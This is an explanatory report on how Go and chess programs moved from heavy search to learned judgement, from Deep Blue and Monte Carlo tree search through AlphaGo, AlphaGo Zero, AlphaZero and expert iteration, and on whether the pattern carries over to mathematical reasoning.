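# From search to learned judgement: AlphaGo, AlphaZero and whether their pattern extends to open mathematical problems

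## Search, learned judgement and what the claimed pattern says

Programs that play board games combine search with judgement to choose moves. Search means examining possible sequences of moves and replies before choosing a move. Judgement means estimating who is winning, or which moves are worth examining, without looking ahead. The chess and Go programs of the 1990s and 2000s relied heavily on search. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, used neural networks for much of its judgement. A neural network's behaviour comes from fitting many adjustable numbers to examples rather than from written rules. AlphaGo's successors, AlphaGo Zero (2017) and AlphaZero (2018), were trained to predict the results of their own searches.

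One simple reading of that sequence is that search finds good moves, training teaches the network to choose them, and the search can then shrink. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo during a sabbatical, makes a similar argument in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* (2026). He argues that the network gradually takes over the work that a large bank of processors did during the match against Lee.

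The claimed pattern matters outside games because language models now work on open mathematical problems by writing out long lines of reasoning. If they follow the course of the Go programs, work that takes a great deal of computation today should take little after further training. Interest in AI for mathematics also led Sarah Dean, who teaches a course on learning by trial and error at Cornell, to revisit AlphaGo. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) describes the system as an assembly of fairly standard parts. The claimed pattern oversimplifies what those parts did and which of them training made unnecessary.

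### Game trees

Chess and Go involve no chance or hidden information, so a tree can in principle represent every way a game could continue. The root is the current position, each branch is a legal move, and each leaf is a finished game. If a typical position has b legal moves (the branching factor) and a typical game lasts d moves (the depth), the tree contains about b^d sequences of moves. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, gives b as about 35 and d as about 80 for chess, and about 250 and 150 for Go. That makes roughly 10^123 sequences for chess and 10^360 for Go, both far more than the estimated 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

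These totals are only orders of magnitude. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly and colleagues, 2012) reported the same two totals but quite different averages, with about 200 moves per turn and 300 turns for Go, and 37 moves per turn and 57 turns for chess.

If a computer could visit the whole tree, a procedure called minimax would find the best move. It starts from the leaves, where the rules settle who has won, and marks each one +1 or −1. Then it works backwards. Where it is Black's turn, the position takes the value of the best continuation for Black; where it is White's turn, it takes the value of the best continuation for White. Written from the point of view of whoever is to move, the rule fits on one line:

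v*(s) = the largest value of −v*(s′), over all positions s′ that one legal move from s can reach

The minus sign is there because a position that is good for the opponent is bad for the player who allowed it. The value at the root is the result of the game under perfect play by both sides. Programs have solved tic-tac-toe and checkers exactly, but the calculation is infeasible for chess and Go. A machine that examined 200 million positions a second for the age of the universe would cover about 10^26 positions, which is far too few.

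A practical program can search only part of the game tree. It can reduce the depth of the search by stopping after some number of moves and estimating the value of the position it has reached. It can also reduce the breadth by considering only the moves that seem plausible. Both reductions need judgement, and the quality of that judgement limits how well the program plays.

### Deep Blue, and Go before AlphaGo

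Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, reduced its search mainly by limiting the depth, or how many moves ahead it looked. It ran minimax with alpha-beta pruning, a standard shortcut that skips branches which cannot change the answer. Where the search stopped, it applied a hand-written evaluation function, a formula that scores features of the position such as the pieces each side has left. Its builders, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, reported speeds of between 100 and 200 million positions a second. This amount of search made up for judgement that was crude compared with a grandmaster's.

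The same design failed in Go, partly because the search tree was so large and partly because positions were hard to evaluate. Counting pieces shows fairly well who is ahead in chess, but a Go player who holds less territory may have the better strategic position, and a stone placed at the start can decide a fight hundreds of moves later. According to Gelly and colleagues, the best hand-written evaluations judged positions at a beginner's level. Amateur Go ranks count down through the kyu grades and then up through the dan grades, and the weaker player needs one free stone per rank of difference for an even game. The strongest classical programs, such as The Many Faces of Go, reached 6 kyu on the KGS Go server, the rank of a middling club player.

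Progress came in 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which needs no evaluation formula. To judge a position, the program plays thousands of games from it to the end, with largely random moves for both sides, and averages the results. The result of one such playout is almost uninformative, but the average gives a usable estimate because a side with a real advantage tends to win more of the games. The moves are randomized because a fixed rule would repeat the same mistakes in every game, and those mistakes would bias the average.

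The "tree search" part decides where to spend the playouts. Each pass, called a simulation, has four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the program walks down the tree it has built so far, preferring moves that have done well or that it has seldom tried.
2. On reaching the edge of the tree it plays a random game to the end.
3. It adds the result to the running tally of wins and visits at every position it passed through.
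4. It adds one new position to the tree.

After many simulations, the tree is deep along the promising lines and shallow elsewhere. With a suitable rule for the first step, the estimates converge on the true minimax values, though this may take a very long time.

The effect on playing strength was large. By 2012 the program Zen had reached 4 dan on KGS, within the top 5% of some 30,000 ranked players. But professionals were still much stronger on the full board. MoGo, which its developers once ran on 800 cores of a Dutch supercomputer, beat the professional Kim Myungwan in 2008 with the maximum handicap of nine stones, and in 2010 Zen needed six stones to beat Aoba Kaori. *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go* (Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, 2013) still described programs as "by far weaker than the best human players".

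There are better figures, on the Elo scale, for how strong Go programs were just before AlphaGo. An Elo rating is a number calculated from a player's results, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. A player with a 200-point lead is expected to win about 75% of games, and one with a 400-point lead about 91%. In Go, 230 points correspond to roughly one amateur dan rank. Silver, Huang and colleagues ran a tournament among the leading programs, allowing at most five seconds a move, and anchored the scale by fixing the rating of the European champion Fan Hui, a 2 dan professional, at 2,908.

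| Program | Search | Highest KGS rank | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GnuGo | older methods, no MCTS | 5 kyu | 431 |
| Fuego | MCTS, 100,000 simulations a move | none given | 1,148 |
| Pachi | MCTS, 400,000 simulations a move | 2 dan | 1,298 |
| Zen | MCTS, 5 seconds a move | 6 dan | 1,888 |
| Crazy Stone | MCTS, 5 seconds a move | 6 dan | 1,929 |

Crazy Stone trailed Fan Hui by 979 points. At that distance the scale predicts about one win in 280 games.

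### Policy, value and where the computation goes

The two kinds of judgement are called the policy and the value function. A policy assigns a probability to each legal move in a position, and a policy network is a neural network trained to give good moves high probabilities. A value function gives the expected result from a position, and a value network is a neural network trained to estimate it. Human players have something like both. Jang points out that strong players resign dozens of moves before the end, sometimes perhaps a hundred, because they can see at a glance how the rest of the game would go. A search uses the policy to consider fewer moves at each position and the value function to look fewer moves ahead.

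A trained network can also play without any search, by choosing the move to which it gives the highest probability in the current position. Used this way, it is called the raw network. The rest of this report uses the raw network's strength to measure how much of the skill is in the network and how much the search adds during play.

Distillation means training a network to reproduce directly what a slower process, such as a larger network or a search, worked out. When a search runs a thousand simulations on a position and selects a move, the position and the move become a training example. After training on millions of these examples, a network begins to produce similar moves immediately.

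Distillation shifts computation from each use of a system to its training. Developers use training compute once, to make the system, and test-time compute every time the system runs. In Go, test-time compute goes to the simulations before each move, which Jang puts at tens of thousands for AlphaGo in the match against Lee. Using more compute in training may let a developer use less per move. Whether this reduces the total depends on how often the system plays.

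### What the short version of the story gets wrong

The original AlphaGo already combined selective search with learned judgement. Against Fan Hui, it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, even though Go has a vastly larger game tree than chess. Earlier Go programs were also selective, since Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) grows its tree unevenly by design, and the strongest of them already used simple policies fitted to the moves of human experts. Learned judgement entered computer Go gradually, and AlphaGo's contribution in 2016 was to improve its quality.

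The other mistake, common in accounts of these systems, is to think that a search first finds the answers, a network then memorises them, and the search is no longer needed. This doesn't fit the original AlphaGo, whose policy network learned first from human games and then from playing earlier versions of itself, with no search in either stage. AlphaGo Zero was the first of these systems to distil a search into its network, and it did this repeatedly in a loop. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, used the current network to guide a search on every move of every training game, trained the network towards the search's choices, and then used the improved network to guide the next round of searches. Copying a fixed search once would do little to push a network beyond that search, but in the loop the target keeps getting stronger.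 Search also stayed in the system, with much of it moved into training.

### Three claims that the pattern runs together

"Training replaced search" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often taken as evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is guidance, meaning that a network lets search reach a given strength with fewer positions. A test would fix a level of play and count the positions a program needs to reach it with and without the network. If the counts are about the same, the claim is false. AlphaGo's comparison with Deep Blue is suggestive but is not this test, because the two programs played different games. Examining a position also takes far more computation with a neural network than with a simple rule. AlphaGo's policy network took 3 milliseconds to choose a move, while the fast policy it used for playouts took 2 microseconds. A program can therefore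 search 1,000 times fewer positions without saving any computation, so a claim that guidance reduces computation needs separate evidence.

Absorption is the stronger claim that a later raw network, playing without search, matches an earlier network that used it. AlphaGo Zero comes close to a clean example. Its raw network was rated 3,055 Elo, against 3,144 for the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui using search. The claim would be false if raw networks had levelled off far below the older searching programs, however long they trained. But a match does not prove that the network gained its strength by learning from search, because later networks usually differ in other ways too. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that a newer architecture alone, trained on the same games, added over 600 Elo points. A convincing experiment would keep the architecture fixed and change only what the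 network learns from.

Replacement is the claim that search stops mattering even at the highest level of play. We can test it by adding search to the best raw network available and seeing whether it gets stronger. With search, AlphaGo Zero rated 5,185, 2,130 points above its raw network. So the same system that nearly confirms absorption counts heavily against replacement, at least as of 2017. Jang makes both points, saying that modern Go programs need little computation at test time and that extra search would still make them stronger.

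These results are compatible because absorption is measured against an older search, while replacement is measured against a search that uses the new, better network. Improving the raw network can also improve the program that searches with it, so the gap between them may persist through any number of generations. The gap is certain to close only if the network learns perfect play, as it easily could in tic-tac-toe. Silver, Huang and colleagues wrote that the optimal solution to Go looked too complex for a policy or value function to approximate directly.

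All three claims have counterparts in mathematics, with proof steps or lines of reasoning in place of moves and the share of problems solved in place of Elo. Guidance would mean fewer attempted steps per theorem. Absorption would mean that a later model can answer briefly what an earlier one could answer only by reasoning at length. Replacement would mean that long reasoning adds nothing, even on the hardest open questions. Absorption is harder to establish in mathematics than in Go, because once someone solves an open problem, the solution can enter the next model's training data, and a quick correct answer may then be just recall.

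## AlphaGo: neural networks guide a tree search

DeepMind built the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui in October 2015 by training three neural networks and a much simpler move predictor in sequence, then combining most of them in a Monte Carlo tree search.

### Training the parts

The first network learned to imitate people. Silver, Huang and colleagues took 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games by players ranked 6 to 9 dan on the KGS server and held back a million of them for testing. They trained a 13-layer policy network to give a high probability to the move the human had played. Each training step nudges the network's adjustable numbers, σ, in the direction that makes the human's move a in position s more likely:

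change in σ ∝ ∂ log p_σ(a|s) / ∂σ

After about three weeks of training on 50 graphics processors (GPUs), the most accurate version picked the human's exact move in 57.0% of the test positions. Other research groups had reached 44.4%.

AlphaGo used a slightly less accurate network instead of that version. Without search, the more accurate network won 69% of its games against the one AlphaGo used. Inside AlphaGo's search it won only 5%, because it took over eleven times as long to evaluate a position and the search examined far fewer of them.

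Predicting a strong amateur's move is also not the same as winning. The second network started as a copy of the first and played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, which kept it from adapting to a single opponent. After each game, the training made every move the network had played more likely if it had won (z = +1) and less likely if it had lost (z = −1):

change in ρ ∝ z × ∂ log p_ρ(a|s) / ∂ρ

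Here ρ stands for the second network's adjustable numbers. A good move in a lost game is penalised as much as the blunder that lost it, and these errors average out only over many games. DeepMind ran about 1.3 million games in a day, and the resulting network beat the imitation network in more than 80% of their games.

With no search at all, the self-play network won 85% of its games against the older search program Pachi, which ran 100,000 simulations a move. Silver, Huang and colleagues compare this with an 11% win rate for earlier work that used imitation alone, but that figure comes from a different network, tested in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014). AlphaGo's own imitation network won 55% of its games against Pachi, even when Pachi ran 400,000 simulations a move. So self-play helped, but by much less than the jump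 from 11% to 85% suggests. It is unclear why the two imitation networks did so differently against Pachi when they predicted human moves about equally well.

The value network estimates who would win if the self-play network played both sides from a given position. Training it on whole human games failed because successive positions differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network could memorise games instead of learning to evaluate positions. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on positions it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The team therefore generated 30 million new games and kept one position from each. The imitation network played a random number of opening moves, the next move was chosen at random, and the self-play network finished the game for both sides. With this data, the error was 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

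The value network was the nearest thing to distillation in the 2015 system. A slower way to estimate a position's expected outcome is to have the self-play network play it out many times and average the results. A single pass through the value network came close to the accuracy of 100 such playouts, with 15,000 times less computation. However, the value network had learned to predict the results of playouts rather than those of a tree search.

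The last part was the fast playout policy, which added up learned weights for small patterns of stones around a move. It matched the human's choice only 24.2% of the time, but one processor thread could use it to play about 1,000 complete games a second from an empty board.

### One simulation, step by step

AlphaGo's search runs the same kind of simulation as earlier Go programs, but the networks supply most of the numbers it uses. The search stores three numbers for each move a from a position s in the tree. The prior P is the probability that the imitation network gave the move, N is the number of simulations that have tried it, and Q is the mean evaluation from those simulations, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

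**Selection.** At each position the simulation takes the move with the highest total of

Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √(visits to all moves from s) / (1 + N(s,a))

The first term favours moves that have done well so far. The second is a bonus that starts in proportion to the prior and shrinks as the move collects visits. The constant c sets how much the bonus counts, and AlphaGo used c = 5. Suppose a position has three legal moves and 100 visits so far, with these invented numbers:

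| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Mean value Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 74 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.38 | 24 | −0.05 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.02 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The square root of 100 is 10, so B's bonus is 5 × 0.38 × 10 / 25 = 0.76. Move A has the better results, but the simulation picks B because it has a fairly high prior and few visits. The simulation then continues down the tree by the same rule, choosing for each player in turn.

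**Expansion.** Eventually the simulation reaches the edge of the tree. Once simulations have tried a move there about 40 times, the search adds the resulting position to the tree. The imitation network runs once on this position, and its output becomes the priors for the moves from there.

**Evaluation.** AlphaGo evaluated the position at the edge of the search tree in two ways and averaged the results. The value network gave an estimate v, and the fast policy played one game from that position to the end, with result z. If v is +0.4 for the player choosing between A, B and C, and that player loses the playout (z = −1), the evaluation is (0.4 − 1) / 2 = −0.3.

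In the **backup** step, the search adds this result to the running average of every move on the path, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves. B now has 25 visits, and its mean falls from −0.05 to −0.06. Its total drops to about 0.67, so the next simulation picks A.

When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the most visited move rather than the one with the highest mean value, since a mean from a few visits may be a fluke.

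Silver, Huang and colleagues found that the imitation network provided better priors for the search than the self-play network, even though the self-play network was stronger. They suggested that this was because human players collectively choose a varied set of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on a single best one. The self-play network therefore affected AlphaGo's games only through the value network it had helped to train.

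### Fewer moves to consider, and fewer moves ahead

The priors cut the breadth of the search. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, but Maddison and colleagues found that the expert's move was among their network's ten highest-ranked moves 94% of the time. Looking four moves ahead involves about 3.9 billion sequences with 250 choices per move, but only 10,000 with ten.

A strict limit of ten moves would be risky, though. If the misses were independent, four expert moves in a row would all make the list only about 78% of the time. AlphaGo's formula avoids this risk because a low prior delays a move without ruling it out. In the example above, if C still had only two visits when the position reached 400 visits, C's bonus would have doubled to 0.67. C would then rank ahead of A, assuming A's mean stayed at 0.30 and A had received most of the extra visits.

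The value network reduces the depth of the search, but it supplied only half of AlphaGo's evaluation of each position. The other half came from the result of a single game played from that position to the end, without branching.

### What each part contributed

Silver, Huang and colleagues measured what each part contributed by switching parts off in different combinations and entering each version in a tournament. Every version had five seconds a move on one machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs. In versions the table lists without a policy network, a simple pattern-based predictor supplied the priors.

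| Policy network | Value network | Playouts | Search | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes | 2,890 |
| yes | no | yes | yes | 2,416 |
| yes | yes | no | yes | 2,177 |
| no | yes | yes | yes | 2,077 |
| no | yes | no | yes | 1,655 |
| yes | no | no | no | 1,517 |
| no | no | yes | yes | 1,457 |

Removing the policy network lowered AlphaGo's rating the most, by 813 points, compared with 713 for the playouts and 474 for the value network. The playouts, the oldest of the three ideas, still contributed more than the value network at this stage. The two worked best together, probably because their errors differ. The value network estimates the outcomes of games between strong players, while a playout plays the actual position out to a definite result, but with weaker moves. Even without playouts, AlphaGo's rating was well above Crazy Stone's 1,929.

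The bottom two rows compare the imitation network, playing without search, with a search that used playouts and no neural networks. The network rated 60 points higher and won 78% of their direct games. A 60-point lead predicts a win rate of only about 59%, so small rating differences in this table are a rough guide.

AlphaGo grew stronger with more computation, but with diminishing returns. In a separate test at two seconds a move, its rating was 2,181 with one GPU and 2,890 with eight. The distributed version, which spread the search over many machines with 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, reached 3,140. Increasing the hardware to 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs added only 28 points. Maddison and colleagues had seen a similar effect with their earlier network. Searching 10,000 playouts a move beat the same network without search in 68% of games, and searching 100,000 beat it in 87%.

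### Fan Hui, Lee Sedol and move 37

On a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. It also won 77% of games in which Crazy Stone started with four free stones. In October 2015, the distributed version won a formal match against Fan Hui 5–0, becoming the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap. Fan Hui won two of five informal games played with much less time. AlphaGo had less time to search in these games and Fan Hui had less time to think, and five games are too few to tell which mattered.

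Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues later rated the version that beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 at 3,739, against 3,144 for the version that played Fan Hui. The newer version had larger networks with more training, and it ran on 48 TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks. Its value network learned from games in which AlphaGo itself chose the moves at high speed, rather than from games between copies of the policy network. The team repeated this process of play and training several times. The published ratings don't separate the effects of these changes.

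The best-known move of the match was AlphaGo's 37th in the second game. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2026), recalled that professional commentators first thought it was a mistake. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. That figure presumably came from a network trained on human moves. If so, the prior did almost nothing to direct the search to the move. With a prior of 0.0001, the formula above gives an unvisited move a bonus of 0.05 after 10,000 simulations and 0.16 after 100,000. The search may take a long time to try such a move, and will then return to it only if its evaluations are good. The raw imitation network would almost certainly have played something else. The search and its evaluations changed the choice, and the value network behind half of each evaluation had learned from self-play rather than human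 games.

Low priors can also hurt, because the search spends little time on the opponent's best reply if its prior is tiny. In the fourth game, Lee played move 78, which Google also put at 1 in 10,000, and went on to win. AlphaGo may have lost because it searched that move too little, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

### Guidance without learning from the search

AlphaGo strongly supports the guidance claim. Unlike the comparison with Deep Blue, the tournament between AlphaGo's own versions is close to a proper test. On the same machine, with five seconds per move, adding the policy network to a search that already had the value network and playouts raised the rating from 2,077 to 2,890. The time limit included running the network, so the better choice of moves more than made up for the slower search.

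AlphaGo gives mixed evidence that a network can absorb what a search works out. Its raw network beat Pachi, an older program that searches, in 85% of games. But that network learned from human games and the results of self-play, so its strength doesn't show that a network can learn from a search. The value network is a better example, though on a smaller scale, because it replaced 100 slow playouts with one quick estimate.

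The imitation network could not replace the search. On its own, it rated 1,373 Elo points below the full program, a gap at which the weaker side should win about one game in 2,700. Some of that gap comes from the value network and the playouts, but AlphaGo could use those only by looking ahead.

The Lee version of AlphaGo moved a little towards learning from search, because its value network trained on the results of games that AlphaGo had played with search. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe no such change for the policy network. Each search counted the visits to every move, and those counts were usually a better guide to good moves than the search's initial priors. AlphaGo used the counts to choose its next move but never to train its policy network.

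## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: a network trained to predict its own search

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, trained its network on the kind of visit counts that AlphaGo had discarded after each move. The network learned to predict how its own search would divide its visits among the legal moves, and which side would win. The program was given only the rules, with no human games, and began training with random play.

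In AlphaGo Zero, a single network replaced AlphaGo's separate policy and value networks. Its input was the placement of the stones over the last eight turns, plus a marker for whose turn it was. It produced a probability p for each of 362 moves (the 361 points of the board, and passing) and an estimate v, between −1 and +1, of the result for the player to move. The search selected moves with nearly the same formula as AlphaGo's, but it evaluated new positions with v alone, without playing games out to the end.

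### The training loop

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues ran self-play, training and testing in parallel. Each cycle went as follows:

1. **Play.** The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself. Before every move, for both sides, it runs a search of 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds.
2. **Record the search.** The program turns the visit counts into a probability for each move, π. In the simplest case this is the move's share of the visits, so a move with 400 of 1,600 visits gets 0.25.
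3. **Record the result.** When the game ends, every position in it receives a label z, which is +1 if the player to move there went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
4. **Train.** The network trains on batches of 2,048 positions drawn at random from the latest 500,000 games. Each step moves p towards π and v towards z.
5. **Test.** After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the current best one, both using search. If it wins more than 55%, it takes over the self-play.

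The program needs some randomness, or it would keep playing the same game. For the first 30 moves, it picks each move with probability proportional to its visits, and after that it plays the most visited move. It also mixes random noise into the priors at the current position, with a weight of one quarter. Without the noise, a move with a prior near zero might get no visits, which would make its target zero and keep its prior near zero in the next round.

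### The loss function and one worked update

Training adjusts the network to reduce a single number, the loss:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. The second, summed over all moves a, is the policy loss, which is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the search's. The third discourages memorising by adding a small penalty on the size of the network's adjustable numbers, θ. AlphaGo Zero set the penalty's weight, c, to 0.0001.

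Suppose a position has three legal moves, and a search of 100 simulations disagrees with the network about which is best:

| Move | Prior p | Visits | Target π | π − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 20 | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| B | 0.30 | 70 | 0.70 | +0.40 |
| C | 0.10 | 10 | 0.10 | 0 |

With natural logarithms, the policy loss is

−(0.2 log 0.6 + 0.7 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.102 + 0.843 + 0.230 = 1.175 nats

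A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. The loss would reach its minimum, 0.802 nats, if the network matched the target exactly. The minimum is above zero because the target spreads its probability over three moves. Training on this position can therefore reduce the loss by at most 0.373 nats.

The last column of the table gives the direction of the change. The network computes a score for each move and converts the scores into probabilities. For this loss, the push on each score is exactly π − p. If one step changed each score by that full amount, the probabilities would become about 0.42, 0.47 and 0.11, and the loss would fall to 0.92. Real steps are much smaller because the network uses the same adjustable numbers for every other position too.

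The value estimate changes at the same time. If v was +0.2 and the player to move lost the game, the squared error is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, and training lowers v.

The next search of a similar position starts with B as a serious candidate and can use its simulations to check B more deeply or find something better. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Jang describes this as moving the first thousand simulations into the network, so that the next thousand start from a stronger player. Exactly the same position rarely recurs outside the opening, so the gain depends on what the network learns carrying over to similar positions.

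### A training target for every move

The original AlphaGo's self-play training rewarded or penalised every move in a game together. Jang illustrates the drawback with two equally strong versions of a program that play 100 games of 300 moves each. One wins 51 games because of a single move that was better than its usual choice. Training on the winners' moves then reinforces that move along with thousands of others that made no difference.

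In AlphaGo Zero, the search gives the network a separate move target for each position, whoever won, so training it to predict moves doesn't require identifying which move decided the game. If a player blundered on move 80 and lost, the search may still have found good moves before and after it, and the network learns those.

Targets for v are much scarcer than targets for the policy. AlphaGo Zero's first training run produced 4.9 million games. At about 150 moves a game, that is over 700 million policy targets but only 4.9 million independent results. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) argues that this shortage can slow the training of v, which also slows the improvement of the policy because the search relies on v.

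### Why search usually improves on the network, and when it doesn't

A search can correct the network because it applies v to many positions several moves ahead, where the consequences of a move are often clearer. If the network overrates a move that loses a group of stones four turns later, v will be low for the positions after the loss, and the search will visit other moves more often. Near the end of the game, the search can reach finished positions, where the rules determine the exact result.

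This works only if v is reasonably accurate. If v had been too high for the positions that follow B in the example above, the search would still have given B 70 visits, the loss would still have been 1.175, and training would have taught the network a mistake. Game results have to correct the error. The program plays B more often, loses more often, and v falls for the positions that B leads to. Those results and the finished positions that the search reaches are the only information in the loop that does not come from the network's own estimates.

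Programs resign lost games to save computation, but resigning can cut off this information. Jang explains that if programs always resign lost games, the final stages disappear from the training data, the network becomes worse at evaluating them, and the bad evaluations spread back through the search. The search can then recommend worse moves than the raw network. AlphaGo Zero played 10% of its games to the end regardless, and used them to set a resignation threshold at which it would have won fewer than 5% of the games it resigned.

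Training starts with a similar problem. The first network's value estimates are meaningless, so a search based on them is of little use. At first the network mainly learns the fairly easy task of telling who has won in nearly finished positions. Its estimates then become accurate for earlier stages of the game too. Jang found that about 50,000 games of random play on a small 9×9 board were enough to train a fairly good value estimate.

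Too few simulations can also make the target worse than the network's own prediction. With 16 simulations and 250 legal moves, at least 234 moves get no visits and a target of zero, however good they are. Gumbel AlphaZero, a later variant, was designed for such small searches. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) explains that it draws a limited set of candidate moves partly at random, drops the weaker ones in rounds, and builds its target from estimated values instead of visit counts. The method has a mathematical guarantee of improvement, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls unusual among variants of MCTS. But *Unitary Synthesis of Clifford+T Circuits with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the guarantee also assumes accurate value estimates at the current position.

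### Expert iteration: the same loop in Hex

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, independently developed the same method and named it expert iteration. The network (the "apprentice") learns to imitate the search (the "expert"), and the improved network then makes the search stronger.

They tested it on Hex, in which two players place stones on a grid of hexagons and each tries to connect their own two sides of the board. Because they used a 9×9 board and modest hardware, their training took about 100,000 times less computation than AlphaGo Zero's. This let them test each half of the loop separately, so their results are especially useful for judging the claims of guidance and absorption.

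They began by training a network to copy a search that ran 10,000 simulations without a network. After training on about 400,000 example positions, the network, playing without search, won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied. So a network can reproduce a fixed search of this size almost completely, at least on a small board.

The form of the target mattered too. A network trained to predict the share of visits the search gave each move was about 50 Elo points stronger than one trained to predict only the move the search chose, although both predicted that move about equally well. Visit shares show when two moves are about equally good, so training penalises the network little for confusing them and focuses on positions where the choice matters.

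Next, Anthony and colleagues put the network's probabilities into the search. The guided search won 97% of games against the plain one with the same number of simulations. Running the network halved the search's speed, but a plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of games against the original plain search. The network therefore saved computation as well as simulations, which AlphaGo's comparison with Deep Blue could not show.

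They then ran the full loop. Using 10,000 simulations a move, the final program won 75.3% of games against MoHex 1.0 when MoHex also used 10,000, and 59.3% when MoHex used 100,000. MoHex used a hand-written theorem prover to rule out bad moves, and versions of it had won every Hex tournament at the Computer Games Olympiad since 2009. The newer MoHex 2.0, which was not available for the test, was about 250 Elo points stronger than 1.0 on a larger board.

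During training, later apprentices comfortably beat earlier experts. The network's design hardly changed in that time, apart from an added output for the value estimate, so this is close to the controlled experiment needed to test the absorption claim.

### What AlphaGo Zero achieved

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice. The first run used a network of 20 residual blocks, each a pair of layers with a shortcut around it, and lasted three days. After 36 hours the program was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had taken months to train. After 72 hours it played that version under the conditions of the Lee match and won 100–0. AlphaGo Zero used 4 TPUs, and the older version used 48.

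The second run trained a network of 40 blocks for 40 days on 29 million games. AlphaGo Zero's main opponent was then AlphaGo Master, which had the same design and training method but had started from human games and used hand-written features of the position. Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017. AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11.

The drop from 48 TPUs to 4 does not count the searches run during training. At 150 moves a game and 1,600 simulations a move, the three-day run used about 1.2 trillion simulations. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) credits the programs' growing efficiency to both better hardware and better algorithms.

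Better network design also helped. The residual design added 600 or more Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks into one added about another 600, although it made move predictions slightly less accurate. Both tests trained the different designs on the same AlphaGo Zero games, so better training data can't explain the gains.

To test the value of learning from search, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues used the network design from the three-day run but trained it on human games. This network predicted 54.3% of professionals' moves, against 49.0% for the self-taught network, but the self-taught program beat it within the first day of training. Both programs used search in these games, so the result shows that the self-taught network guided search better, but not how the two networks would have compared without search.

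The program sometimes learned things in an odd order. It discovered standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later dropped some of them for variations of its own. But it was slow to learn ladders, forced captures that can run across the whole board, even though human beginners learn them early.

### AlphaZero and Stockfish

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, applied the loop to three games with one program, AlphaZero. It no longer exploited the symmetry of the Go board, and it predicted the expected result instead of the chance of winning, since chess games can end in a draw. It always used the latest network for self-play instead of applying the 55% test. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game.

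Self-play ran on 5,000 TPUs, and 16 newer TPUs trained the network. Because so many machines worked at once, training took only about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi (Japanese chess) and 13 days for Go. In Go, AlphaZero won 61% of its games against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, and in shogi it won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion.

AlphaZero's chess opponent was Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, which then combined a hand-written evaluation with a fast alpha-beta search. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew 839. Counting draws as half a win, it scored 57%, a lead of only about 50 Elo points. Strong chess programs draw so often that even a clearly better one gains only a small lead. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) gives different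 figures because it describes an earlier match of 100 games, in which AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

In the 2018 tests, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. AlphaZero won even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, when it examined about one ten-thousandth as many positions. Measured by positions examined, this is strong evidence that the network's guidance made the search more efficient.

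Searching fewer positions than Stockfish does not show that AlphaZero used less computation, because AlphaZero did far more arithmetic on each one. Its network takes roughly 1.5 billion multiplications to evaluate a chess position, judging by the size of its layers. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores and spent about 2,000 cycles on a position, if each core ran at 3 billion cycles a second. AlphaZero used TPUs, which are built for this kind of multiplication, so the two programs could run for the same time while doing very different amounts of arithmetic.

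### MuZero: learning the rules to search over

AlphaZero's search needs the rules of the game to work out which position follows each move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which removed this requirement by learning to predict the consequences of its moves.

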